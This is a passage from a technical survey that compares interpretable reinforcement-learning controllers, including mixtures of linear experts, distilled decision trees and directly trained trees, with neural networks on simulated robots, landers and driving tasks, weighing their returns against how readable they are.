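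In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) doubted that linear policies are readable with many state variables and few zero weights. They built a policy from examples instead. It stores up to 40 states that the robot has visited, each with a fixed action. At every step, the policy averages the stored actions, giving more weight to those whose states are closest to the current one. If no stored state is close, the torques fall towards zero. A person can look at each stored pose and its action.

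With 40 stored states, the Ant policy contained 1,488 numbers and scored higher than neural networks with 6,544. The Walker2d policies never learned to walk. Akrour and colleagues found policies with fewer stored states much easier to inspect, but the neural networks outperformed policies with the fewest states they tried on all seven tasks.

Purely linear policies did badly in experiments by Akrour and colleagues, who used heavier robots and a different simulator, PyBullet. This fits Recht's suspicion that the 2018 scores were partly due to MuJoCo, although the group also trained its linear policies with a different algorithm.

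### Eight linear controllers and a router

A single linear policy has to use the same weights when a foot is in the air and when it is on the ground. One remedy is to switch between several linear policies. At the AAAI conference in 2025, Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues presented a method that does this, called *SMOSE*, short for "sparse mixture of shallow experts". It uses eight linear policies, called experts, and a linear router that chooses one of them at every step. The router calculates a weighted sum of the state variables for each expert, and the expert with the highest sum sets all the torques. The policy resembles a decision tree with a linear rule at each leaf, except that every choice of expert depends on all the state variables at once.

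SAC trains the router and the experts together, with an added penalty if some experts get much more use than others. A neural network estimates future rewards during training, but the finished policy does not use it.

The simplest example is Reacher, a flat arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target. The policy sees eleven numbers but relies almost entirely on four: the target's coordinates (x, y) and the fingertip's position relative to the target (Δx, Δy). Suppose that the target is at (0.10, 0.05) and the fingertip is at (0.15, −0.05), so Δx = 0.05 and Δy = −0.10. With the rounded weights that Vincze and colleagues print, the three highest scores are:

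```
Expert 4:  4.1y + 2.1Δx − 6.0Δy  =  0.91
Expert 3:  3.9y − 5.8Δy          =  0.78
Expert 1:  2.7y − 5.6Δy          =  0.70
```

Expert 4 wins, and its two formulas set the torques:

```
first joint:   −3.9x   =  −0.39
second joint:   2.9Δy  =  −0.29
```

Anyone with a pocket calculator can calculate the torques, but explaining why they are good is harder. Vincze and colleagues interpret Expert 4 as moving the fingertip away from the target. But a negative torque on the second joint turns the forearm clockwise, which lowers the fingertip if the forearm points right and raises it if the forearm points left. The printed formulas for Expert 4 don't include the arm's angles, so a reader can't tell from them whether the fingertip rises or falls.

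Switching adds another difficulty, because a reader needs to know where the boundaries between experts lie as well as what each expert does. If the fingertip is instead at (0.06, −0.05), Expert 4's score drops to 0.72 and Expert 3 takes over, setting torques of about −0.05 and −0.96. Expert 4 would still have set −0.39 and −0.29, because neither of its formulas uses Δx.

On the walking robots there is much more to read. The Walker2d policy has eight scores and 48 torque formulas. In the appendix, Vincze and colleagues write them out after dropping the smaller weights, and one of Expert 5's formulas still looks like this:

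```
right lower leg =   4.7 × torso angle
                 − 14.6 × right thigh angle
                 − 13.0 × right lower leg angle
                 + 10.5 × left thigh angle
                 + 10.1 × left lower leg angle
```

Their commentary on such formulas often describes what an expert's purpose is "likely" to be. Mistakes are also easy to miss. In the simple Reacher policy, the formula printed for Expert 1 gives the target's x-coordinate a weight of 1, while the chart of the same weights shows −7.1.

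Vincze and colleagues also fit small decision trees that predict when the router will choose each expert. These trees imitate the router but don't run the robot, so they are the kind of explanation Rudin warns about.

### SMOSE against neural networks

Vincze and colleagues trained each policy ten times, for a million steps each time, and tested every resulting policy on 100 runs. They did the same for SAC networks of several sizes. The PPO returns come from a public benchmark.

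| Robot | Parameters in SMOSE | SMOSE | SAC network of about equal size | Large SAC network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 1,872 | 4,224 | 4,021 | 4,358 | 3,362 |
| Hopper | 672 | 2,816 | 3,224 | 2,636 | 2,312 |
| Ant | 3,808 | 3,245 | 4,894 | 5,255 | 2,327 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,872 | 7,310 | 8,992 | 11,810 | 2,308 |
| Reacher | 480 | −5.5 | −4.0 | −3.8 | −6.6 |
| Swimmer | 360 | 45 | 72 | 69 | 93 |

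The large networks have about 70,000 to 77,000 parameters and the PPO networks about 5,000 to 6,500.

Whether SMOSE matches a neural network depends on the threshold used. Of the registered thresholds listed earlier for these robots, it passes only HalfCheetah's (4,800) and misses those for Hopper, Ant and Swimmer. It also passes the lower threshold of 2,000 that Kohler and colleagues set for Hopper and Walker2d.

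SMOSE scores higher than a network of about the same size on Walker2d and lower on the other five robots. The gaps on Hopper and Reacher are small compared with the variation in the results, but those on Ant and HalfCheetah are not.

SMOSE gets 97% of the large network's return on Walker2d, 62% on both Ant and HalfCheetah, and slightly more than 100% on Hopper. The Hopper result means little because the large network did worse there than the smaller ones. The best network returns reported elsewhere are higher than the large network's. SMOSE reaches 63% of the best return listed for Walker2d and 42% of TD7's return on HalfCheetah.

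### The cost of size and the cost of linearity

On HalfCheetah, SMOSE scores 4,500 points below the large network. SMOSE is both much smaller and made of linear experts, and comparing it with a network of equal size separates the two effects. Shrinking the network from 73,484 parameters to 1,842 lowers the score by 2,818 points, from 11,810 to 8,992. Replacing the small network with linear experts lowers it by another 1,682, to 7,310. Nearly two thirds of the shortfall therefore comes from size, and might occur in any policy that small, whether or not it is interpretable.

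The split between size and linearity is different on other robots. On Ant, making the controller smaller lowers the score by only 361 points and making it linear lowers it by 1,649, although three of the ten SMOSE runs went badly and pulled its average down. On Walker2d, SMOSE beats the network of equal size, so linearity doesn't lower the score.

These figures also depend on which parameters one counts. For any single action, SMOSE uses only the router and one expert, or 360 of its 1,872 parameters on HalfCheetah. A network with 372 parameters scored 7,214 there, slightly less than SMOSE. Someone checking a single action by hand could therefore say that linearity does not lower the score, but reading the whole policy requires counting all eight experts.

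The totals seem to include parameters for the random noise that SAC adds during training and that the finished policy drops. Without them, SMOSE has 1,008 parameters on HalfCheetah and the "equal" network has about 1,656, so part of the 1,682-point gap might be due to SMOSE's smaller size. An experiment with more experts suggests that this part is small. Vincze and colleagues report 7,925 points with 16 experts, which make the finished policy larger than the network's, and 7,970 with 32, still about 1,000 points behind the network. With three experts, SMOSE scored 6,350, which is 13% below the 1,008-parameter policy, but there was less than half as much to read.

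### Black boxes that lost

SMOSE scored higher than PPO, a standard method for training neural-network controllers, on every robot except Swimmer, and more than three times as high on HalfCheetah. An engineer could easily have deployed a PPO network, assuming that good performance required an opaque model. Under Rudin's weaker proposal, companies would report how well interpretable alternatives perform, so that engineer would have found a better policy with fewer parameters.

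SAC and PPO both train black-box networks of the same kind, but the SAC networks did far better on HalfCheetah, so the difference must come largely from training. A win over PPO is therefore weak evidence of how well the best possible network would do.

Poor training can hide what a readable policy can do in the same way. On Swimmer, SMOSE scored 45, while the single linear policies of 2018 scored 361 after the same number of steps, and evolved formulas have reached about 280. SMOSE's eight experts could match any single linear policy by all having the same weights, so the form of the policy can't explain the low score. The SAC networks did almost as badly, at about 70. The performance lost by using linear policies on Ant and HalfCheetah may also be partly due to a failure to find the best weights.

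## Decision trees distilled from neural networks, 2018 to 2026

Random search suits a linear policy because each weight can be adjusted slightly. A decision tree is harder to improve this way because each test involves a choice of variable, and no small adjustment turns a test of body tilt into a test of knee angle. Researchers have therefore often used distillation, in which they first train a neural network (the teacher) and then fit a tree to copy it. The finished tree controls the machine without the network.

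Training a decision tree to copy a neural network controller is an ordinary prediction problem, with states as the inputs and the network's actions as the labels. CART can fit a tree to this data in seconds.

### Learning from the tree's own mistakes

If the tree learns only from states that the teacher visited, it has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The usual remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in 2011:

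1. Run the teacher and record every state with the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Run the tree. For each state it reaches, look up what the teacher would have done there, and add the state and the teacher's action to the records.
4. Fit a new tree to all the records and go back to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the one with the best return.

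DAgger can still produce very bad trees in some rounds. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, Cichocki (2025) applied DAgger to three MuJoCo tasks. One was Inverted Pendulum, a version of cart-pole in which the force on the cart can be any number between −3 and 3. One tree kept the pole up for all 10,000 steps. A few rounds later, DAgger produced a tree with almost the same structure and a similarly low error on the training data, but it scored only 597.

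According to Cichocki, the good tree never let the pole tip far, so its runs added thousands of records of a nearly upright pole and none of a falling one. The next tree therefore fitted the common states well and the dangerous ones badly. After this bad tree had dropped the pole a few times, records of falling poles accumulated and the scores recovered. DAgger keeps the best tree, so the bad one would not have reached a real machine. But Cichocki warns that an expert reading the bad tree could easily approve a dangerous policy, because it looked so much like the good one.

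In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) found a similar gap between agreement and return in the version of lunar lander with four actions. They copied a DQN network as a tree and as a linear policy (a logistic regression). The tree chose the network's action in 78% of states and the logistic regression in 73%, yet the tree earned 46% of the network's return and the logistic regression earned 198%. The logistic regression could earn almost double the network's return only because the network performed poorly. With a PPO teacher, the tree earned 82% of the network's return and the logistic regression 99%. They trained the copies only on states that the network had visited, without DAgger's corrections, which may have hurt the trees.

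### Why VIPER gives some states more weight

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama developed VIPER mainly because software can prove safety properties of a decision tree much faster than those of a neural network (*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, 2018). VIPER is a modified version of DAgger that gives more weight to dangerous states.

VIPER needs two quantities for each state s. V(s) is the return still to come if the teacher acts from now on. Q(s, a) is the return still to come if the controller takes action a once and the teacher acts after that. The difference V(s) − Q(s, a) is therefore the cost of taking action a at that moment. VIPER weights each state by the cost of the worst action there:

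w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

Suppose a cart-pole run has 400 steps left. If the pole is upright, the controller can undo a wrong push at the next step, so the state's weight is close to 0. If the pole is about to pass the angle that ends the run, a wrong push loses all the remaining points, so the weight is close to 400. Before fitting each tree, VIPER samples a new training set from the records, picking states with probability proportional to their weights. Near-falls then dominate the training set even if they are rare in the records.

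Bastani and colleagues justify this weighting with an identity. The sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over a run, where a is the action the tree took at each step, equals on average the return that the tree loses relative to its teacher. The weight uses the worst action instead of the tree's action, so it is an upper bound on each term in that sum. Their formal guarantee doesn't cover trees, however, because it assumes a smoother fitting problem than the one CART solves.

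They also constructed an example in which counting disagreements with the teacher ranks two policies in the wrong order. The controller starts in the middle of a corridor. A side door just before the left end leads to a reward, and the right end holds a slightly smaller one. The teacher walks left and takes the door. A policy that always walks left matches the teacher at every step except the one at the door but earns nothing, while a policy that always walks right disagrees at almost every step and earns nearly the full reward.

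In the Atari game Pong, with inputs such as the positions of the ball and paddle, the smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes using VIPER and 7,967 using plain DAgger. For a score of 20 out of 21, the smallest trees had 127 and 3,459 nodes, respectively. On a version of cart-pole, a tree with one test and two leaves was enough for a perfect score.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, couldn't reproduce the saving. Weighted and unweighted trees of the same size scored about the same on Pong. The group's trees used different tests, and they limited the number of leaves where Bastani and colleagues had limited the depth, so both results may be right.

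The weight given to each state depends on finding the worst action, which is easy with three choices but hard with six real-valued torques. When actions are continuous, Kohler and colleagues use plain DAgger and weight all states equally.

### A tree with 9,757 nodes

Bastani and colleagues also distilled a PPO network for HalfCheetah into a decision tree. The tree's return was 4,014, or 96% of the network's 4,189. They report a single figure for each, with no measure of spread, so the 175-point gap could be noise.

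The tree had 9,757 nodes, of which 4,878 were tests and 4,879 were leaves. If each leaf stores six torques, the tree contains about 34,000 numbers, counting one threshold per test. The PPO networks in the comparison with SMOSE had only 5,000 to 6,500 parameters, so this tree may well contain more numbers than the network it replaced.

Tracing a single action is much easier. If the tree is well balanced, each state passes through 12 or 13 tests before reaching its leaf, and an engineer could check them in a minute or two. That would help investigators explain why a motor moved as it did after an accident, but it would not help much before deployment, when someone has to approve all 4,879 leaves and work out how the robot moves from one to the next.

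Neither the tree nor its teacher network reached the registered threshold return of 4,800. In the same year, Mania and colleagues got a return of 5,024 from a linear policy with 102 weights. The distillation experiment shows that an enormous tree can closely copy a mediocre network.

### How many leaves a smooth rule needs

A tree with L leaves can use at most L different actions to copy a smooth rule. Suppose the teacher's rule is u = x for x from −1 to 1, and the tree must stay within 0.1 of it. Each leaf's fixed action can cover a stretch of x no longer than 0.2, so the tree needs at least ten leaves.

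With more variables, the number multiplies. Let the rule be the average of d variables, each between −1 and 1:

u = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d) / d

In an axis-aligned tree, the states that reach a given leaf form a box. From the lowest corner of the box to the highest, u rises by the average side length. A fixed action can be within 0.1 of every value of u in the box only if that rise is at most 0.2.

The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means then limits the volume of the box. It states that the geometric mean of the sides is never larger than their average, so

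(w₁ × w₂ × … × w_d)^(1/d) ≤ 0.2, and the volume is at most 0.2^d.

The boxes have to fill the whole space, which has volume 2^d, so the tree needs at least 2^d / 0.2^d = 10^d leaves. A regular grid of cubes with sides of 0.2 achieves this minimum. Two variables require 100 leaves, four require 10,000, and HalfCheetah's 17 would require 10¹⁷. Even if errors of up to 0.5 were accepted, the tree for HalfCheetah would still need 2¹⁷ leaves, or 131,072. A linear policy reproduces the same rule exactly with d weights, each equal to 1/d.

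The weak point of this argument is that it requires the tree to be accurate everywhere. If the 17 variables were random and independent, their average would usually be close to zero, and a single-leaf tree that always output 0 would be within 0.1 about half the time. A robot's states are even more restricted. A steady gait repeats itself, so the states lie near a closed loop and the tree needs most of its leaves there. Feedback also corrects some of the tree's errors, so they reduce returns less.

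So the calculation doesn't prove that a small tree must fail on HalfCheetah. A small tree is most likely to fail when disturbances push a robot away from its usual cycle of movement in many directions and each needs an accurate response. A robot hopping on one leg seems more vulnerable to this than a swimming robot, which can't fall over.

### What trees of up to 1,024 leaves keep

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten trained networks into decision trees of at most 1,024 leaves. On the four tasks with a small set of discrete actions, the trees performed within about 3% of the networks or better. The table gives results for the six tasks with continuous actions. The figures after ± show the spread of the returns.

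| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (continuous push) | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| Lunar lander (two throttles) | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The HalfCheetah tree achieved 56% of its teacher's return and the Walker2d tree achieved 46%. Ringer and Tokic think the cap on leaves probably caused the shortfall. The HalfCheetah tree still passes the library's registered threshold of 4,800. The library has no threshold for Walker2d, so Ringer and Tokic set their own at 1,500. The Walker2d tree passes it but would fail the threshold of 2,000 that Kohler and colleagues used in their 2025 comparison. The Walker2d tree's returns varied very widely, which suggests that the robot walked well in some runs and fell early in others.

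A tree with 1,024 leaves is far too large to read, so the Delft thesis is useful because it also tests smaller ones. Cichocki concludes that small trees can replicate strong networks, and they did on two of the three tasks. Twelve leaves were enough to match the TD3 teacher on Inverted Pendulum and on Swimmer, where the teacher scored 354. Trees with fewer than ten leaves did badly on both.

On Hopper, the third task, the teacher scored 3,766. Trees with fewer than 50 leaves scored below 1,000, and trees with 1,000 leaves reached only about 3,000. Cichocki suggests two possible reasons: Hopper has more state variables than the other two tasks, and its runs end when the robot falls. Early endings can't fully explain losses like this, since HalfCheetah runs always last the full 1,000 steps and the tree for that robot still lost 44% of the return.

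Readable decision trees that match a neural network's performance exist for continuous control. The tasks so far are balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car out of a valley, and propelling a swimmer with two motors.

### Pruning a lunar lander

Ringer and Tokic also tried to shrink their trees. Their most successful method counts how often each node comes into use during test runs and removes the least-used ones. Some rarely used nodes deal with emergencies, so the method reruns the tree after each cut and undoes the cut if the return has dropped too far. These are some of the steps for the lander with two throttles, whose teacher returned 262:

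| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 ± 96 |
| 654 | 219 ± 126 |
| 126 | 164 ± 150 |
| 33 | 194 ± 119 |
| 32 | 206 ± 91 |
| 31 | 168 ± 157 |

Shrinking the tree from 1,024 leaves to 126 lowered its score by 73 points, but shrinking it further to 32 recovered more than half of that loss. The 32-leaf tree fits on a page and narrowly passes the registered threshold of 200.

The rewards for landing and crashing differ by 200 points, so a spread of 150 probably reflects a mixture of good landings and failures. Some of the 32-leaf tree's advantage may also be luck, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Removing a single leaf lowered the average by 38 points. An engineer would have to test this tree again on fresh runs before using it.

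Still, the recovery suggests that the number of leaves did not limit the 126-leaf tree's performance. CART had grown the tree to copy the teacher's actions, and some of its leaves evidently either did not improve the landing or made it worse.

### Chattering

A tree can also earn a good return while behaving in ways that could damage a real machine. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a TD3 network for Inverted Pendulum into a tree seven levels deep, with at most 128 leaves. Both the network and the tree balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs. But the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right, while the network made small, smooth corrections. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this rapid switching, known as chattering, could cause severe wear in real hardware.

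Chattering occurs because each leaf has a fixed action. Suppose the pole needs a steady push of 0.1 and the nearest leaves hold −1 and +1. The tree can supply 0.1 only on average, by pushing right on 55 of every 100 steps and left on the other 45. The return stays perfect because the reward for this task is the number of steps survived.

HalfCheetah's reward includes a penalty for torque. A joint whose torque command alternates between −1 and +1 is penalized 0.1 per step, compared with 0.001 for a steady command of 0.1. This penalty is small next to the several points per step that a fast robot receives for its speed, and the reward does not penalize gear wear.

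A neural network also has to alternate between left and right in ordinary cart-pole, where those are the only choices. In mountain car, a full push one way or the other is a good policy, so a tree loses little there. Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter that averages out rapid changes. The filter would be part of the policy, so a reviewer would have to consider how much it delays an emergency correction.

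They also helped their tree by giving it an extra input called "pole urgency", which is the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity. A split on this input tests a weighted sum of two variables, so the tree was partly oblique even though CART fitted it in the usual way.

### Tests on differences

Oblique tests remove much of the problem in the leaf calculation. To copy the average of d variables, an oblique tree can test the average itself and cut the range from −1 to 1 into ten slices, so it needs ten leaves for any d. But each leaf still holds a fixed action. If a robot has six torques that vary independently between −1 and 1, and each must be within 0.1 of the teacher's, one leaf covers a range of only 0.2 in each torque, and the tree again needs a million leaves.

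INTERPRETER, a method Kohler and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds trees that can test either a single variable or the difference between two, which is a restricted kind of oblique test. It then converts the tree into a short Python program. With on-screen object positions as inputs, its 64-node trees matched or beat their teacher networks in six of eight Atari games. Axis-aligned trees performed far worse.

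The Pong program was also short enough to correct by hand. One of its six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle, which normally tracks the height of the ball almost perfectly, so the policy could fail if the opponent stopped moving. Kohler and colleagues changed that test to use the ball's height instead, and the program then played equally well whether or not the opponent moved, without any retraining.

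The difference between two variables is easy to understand when both are positions on the same screen, but it can be much harder to understand elsewhere. In a farming simulation, INTERPRETER reproduced an expert's fertiliser policy exactly, but one of its tests is whether soil nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. It's not obvious what subtracting days from a quantity of nitrogen means. The policy was also easy for a tree to copy, because the expert only ever used three doses.

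The problem is more serious in the Atari trees of Qian and colleagues. On Road Runner, the trees achieved 99% of a DQN network's return and 103% of a PPO network's. But their branches test conditions such as whether feature 13 is below 0.81, where feature 13 is one of 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the image. A reader can follow the branches without knowing what the tests mean in the game.

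On the MuJoCo robots, Kohler and colleagues report that INTERPRETER matched its teachers on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed on Walker2d and Hopper. The largest trees had 64 nodes, or about 32 leaves. The Swimmer result agrees with the Delft thesis. The HalfCheetah result is hard to reconcile with that of Ringer and Tokic, who used the same distillation method, allowed 32 times as many leaves and kept only 56% of the return. Kohler's group also found in its 2025 comparison that small policies generally fell short on these robots. The HalfCheetah match deserves little weight until someone repeats it.

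### Formulas at the leaves

Putting a linear formula at each leaf gets round the limit of L actions altogether, since the torques can then vary smoothly within a leaf. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, combine such leaves with fully oblique tests. Their method works in three stages:

1. Run the network and group the states it visits into clusters, so that common states don't swamp rare ones. Then sample new states near the centres of the clusters and record the network's action for each.
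2. Look for the weighted sum and threshold that best divide the states in two, meaning that linear formulas fitted to each side copy the network with the smallest squared error. Repeat on each side.
3. Delete weights that make little difference, and merge neighbouring regions if one formula can serve both.

A DAgger loop around these stages adds states that the copy reaches by itself. For the continuous version of mountain car, the result can be as short as two regions with one formula each:

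```
region 1:  push = 0.8 × position + 0.4
region 2:  push = 0.6 × position − 0.5 × velocity − 0.9
```

Position and velocity are rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the first formula always produces a push to the right and the second a push to the left. This policy performed as well as the network.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with axis-aligned trees on nine tasks. For each task, they trained three networks with DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, distilled each network three times and tested every resulting tree on 1,000 runs. One of the tasks, inverted double pendulum, is to balance two poles on a cart, with one pole hinged to the top of the other. The researchers counted tree sizes by their own rule.

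| Task | ORCAID, share of network's return | ORCAID, size | Axis-aligned tree, share of network's return | Axis-aligned tree, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 92% | 59 | 93% | 1,625 |
| Lunar lander | 90% | 316 | 39% | 4,099 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103% | 146 | 5% | 4,147 |
| Reacher | 80% | 457 | 56% | 3,328 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 62 | 95% | 2,384 |
| Hopper | 89% | 720 | 17% | 4,238 |
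| HalfCheetah | 78% or 84% | 3,215 | 47% | 6,032 |

The HalfCheetah entry has two figures because the results summary gives 78%, but the breakdown by tree depth gives 84% for a tree of the same depth and size.

ORCAID achieves much higher returns on the harder tasks, but the reported sizes exaggerate its advantage. For each leaf of an axis-aligned tree, the counting rule counts every state variable plus every test on the path to the leaf, although the leaf stores only its actions. The rule implies that the axis-aligned trees for Hopper and HalfCheetah had only about 200 leaves. A HalfCheetah tree of that size stores roughly 1,400 numbers, less than half as many as ORCAID's policy. The small number of leaves also explains part of the poor return, since Cichocki's trees for Hopper kept improving up to 1,000 leaves.

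Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. When they replaced the formulas with fixed actions, the share of the return fell from 92% to 78% on Pendulum and from 90% to 83% on Swimmer. Removing the DAgger loop, which trains the copy on situations its own actions lead to, made no difference on Pendulum but lowered the share on Swimmer from 90% to 72%.

For Hopper, ORCAID's 89% with 720 numbers is a much better tradeoff between performance and size than any axis-aligned tree has achieved. It is less clear whether a person could understand those 720 numbers. On HalfCheetah, the policy is about one-fortieth the size of its teacher, which had roughly 129,000 weights, but more than 30 times the size of a single linear policy. Its return is still at least 16% below that of a network trained for only 250,000 steps, a quarter as many as the networks in the SMOSE comparison.

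Whatever form the tree takes, all these methods train it to imitate the teacher, even when a different behavior would suit it better. For example, the teacher may run by adjusting six torques slightly at every step, which a tree with 30 fixed actions will copy badly. A gait built from a few strong pushes might suit the small tree much better. Marton and colleagues describe what is lost in copying as information loss, and they train trees directly on the reward to avoid it.

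## Decision trees trained directly on the task, 2019 to 2026

Direct training fits the tree to the task's reward without a teacher. Neural networks learn from reward through gradients. The training algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the return, then moves all the weights slightly in the directions that help. An ordinary decision tree provides almost no useful gradient, because moving a threshold from 0.30 to 0.31 usually changes no action, and when it does change one, the action jumps from one leaf's value to another's.

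### Soft trees and the cost of hardening them

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a soft tree and converted it into an ordinary one afterwards. Alberto Suárez and James Lutsko had used soft trees for prediction in 1999. A test in a soft tree produces a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no:

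p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n − c)))

The x's are the state variables, the w's are weights, c is the threshold and α sets how steeply p rises from 0 to 1. The tree follows both branches at once, giving one a share p and the other a share 1 − p, and its output is the weighted average of all the leaves. The formula is smooth, so PPO can train a soft tree as it would a network. But the tree is hardly more readable than a small network, because every test uses every variable and every leaf contributes to every action.

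Hardening turns the soft tree into an axis-aligned one. Each test keeps only the variable with the largest weight, α becomes infinite so that p is always 0 or 1, and each leaf keeps only its most likely action. The hardened tree is therefore a different policy from the one PPO trained.

Suppose a pole leans 0.1 radians to the left but is turning to the right at 0.5 radians per second. A soft test with α = 1 might check whether angle + 0.9 × angular velocity is above 0. The sum is −0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35, which makes p about 0.587. If the two leaves hold +1 (push right) and −1 (push left), the soft tree outputs 0.587 − 0.413, or about 0.17, which is a gentle push to the right. The hardened test uses only the angle, which is negative, so the hardened tree pushes left at full strength.

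Silva and colleagues measured this loss on four tasks. In the wildfire task, two drones track spreading fires, and in the StarCraft II task, three units hunt enemies in a video game. The last column gives results for trees that CART fitted to the best model's actions, without DAgger's corrections.

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Neural network | Tree fitted to recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
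| Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 66.3 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 | −88.0 | 87.7 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 | −3.0 |

Hardening barely lowered the tree's score on cart-pole, and the hardened tree for wildfire tracking still did much better than the network. On the lander, hardening lowered the score by 186 points. The soft tree's small lead over the network on that task means little, since both scored less than half of the 200 points that count as a safe landing.

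The choice of training algorithm also mattered. Silva and colleagues analyzed a chain of four states in which the best threshold is 2.5. Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and picks the highest, had five thresholds at which learning would stop, only one of which was right. A policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy itself, had a single stopping point at about 2.465. Silva and colleagues therefore used PPO, a policy gradient method.

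Hardening a soft tree lowers its return far more when actions are real numbers. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), Paleja, Chen and colleagues adapted soft trees to such tasks and then hardened them. The return fell from a perfect 1,000 to 5 on Inverted Pendulum, from 226 to −452 on the two-throttle lunar lander, and from 465 to about −43,500 on a lane-keeping task. Hardening restricts a tree with two leaves to two actions, whereas the soft version can also produce any action between them.

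### Hard tests and linear leaves

Paleja and colleagues avoided the conversion by keeping the tests hard throughout training. Their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) use the straight-through trick. Each test gives a yes or no when the tree acts, but the training algorithm calculates gradients using the slope of the soft test.

In the ICCT paper's example, the state variables are 2 and 3, the weights are 2 and 1, and the constant c is 1. The first variable has the larger weight, so the test becomes 2x₁ − 1 > 0, or x₁ > 0.5. The left side of the first inequality equals 3, and a soft test would output 0.95 for that value. The ICCT rounds this up to 1 and takes the "yes" branch, but the gradient calculation still uses the slope at 0.95. A similar substitution gives the unused variable's weight a gradient, so a later update can make that weight the larger one and switch the test to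 that variable. These gradients are approximate, but the policy at the end of training is exactly the one that will run.

The other change is at the leaves, where ICCTs can hold linear formulas. The designer decides in advance how many variables each formula may use, from none (a constant) to all of them, and training picks which. This is one leaf of a lunar lander policy with one variable per formula:

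```
if the left leg is off the ground,
   horizontal velocity is above −0.07
   and angular velocity is above 0:
      main engine  = 2.1 × angle + 0.2
      side engines = 9.8 × angle − 0.5
```

Paleja and colleagues used SAC to train each kind of policy five times on six tasks, which were Inverted Pendulum, the lander and four driving tasks. In lane keeping, the policy sets the steering angle on a curving road. In the two ring tasks, it controls one car on a circular road to smooth the flow of simulated human drivers, and in figure-8 it does the same on a road that crosses itself. The number of leaves is in brackets.

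| Task | Distilled tree (DAgger) | ICCT, constant leaves | ICCT, two variables per formula | ICCT, all variables | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 776.6 (32) | 984.0 (32) | 1,000 (4) | 1,000 (2) | 1,000 |
| Lunar lander (two throttles) | 184.7 (32) | 192.4 (32) | 258.4 (8) | 300.5 (8) | 298.5 |
| Lane keeping | 395.2 (16) | 374.2 (16) | 458.5 (16) | 476.6 (16) | 478.2 |
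| Single-lane ring | 121.5 (16) | 120.5 (16) | 121.9 (16) | 120.7 (16) | 121.7 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,249.4 (31) | 1,271.7 (16) | 1,280.4 (16) | 1,248.6 (16) | 1,011.9 |
| Figure-8 | 1,113.8 (16) | 1,003.8 (16) | 1,088.6 (16) | 994.1 (16) | 1,104.3 |

On the lander, an ICCT with eight linear leaves scored over 100 points more than a tree with 32 constant leaves and matched a network with 68,610 parameters. The ICCT has 165 numbers, 144 of them in the leaf formulas. Its score counts as a match by the strictest of the three standards set out earlier, at least against the networks in this study.

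Using fewer variables in each formula made the tree easier to read but lowered its score. The eight-leaf lander tree scored 190 with one variable per formula, 258 with two and 276 with three. It matched the network only when every formula used all eight variables. Someone who just needs the craft to land could stop at two variables, which take 101 numbers and comfortably clear the 200-point threshold.

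Linear leaves made little difference on the ring and figure-8 roads. Every ICCT and network in the study scored between 120 and 122 on the single-lane ring, so that task can't be used to distinguish good forms of policy from bad ones. A distilled tree with 16 constant leaves got the best score on figure-8. Lane keeping is more like the lander, because the policy has to adjust its steering smoothly, and there linear leaves raised the score by about 100 points.

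Small details of the training method had large effects. Without changing the form of the tree, Paleja and colleagues tried a common alternative called Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise when the tree chooses its variables and branches. With two variables per formula, the lander's score fell from 258 to 162, and the lane-keeping score from 459 to −561.

### Where the 33% comes from

In their abstract, Paleja and colleagues report that ICCTs do as well as the alternatives or beat them "by up to 33%" in driving. The figure comes from the multi-lane ring, where they trained networks of three sizes:

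| Policy | Parameters | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Best ICCT (three variables per formula) | 269 | 1,280.8 ± 7.7 |
| Small network | 221 | 646.4 ± 151.2 |
| Medium network | 3,266 | 1,239.5 ± 4.2 |
| Large network | 83,458 | 1,011.9 ± 141.3 |

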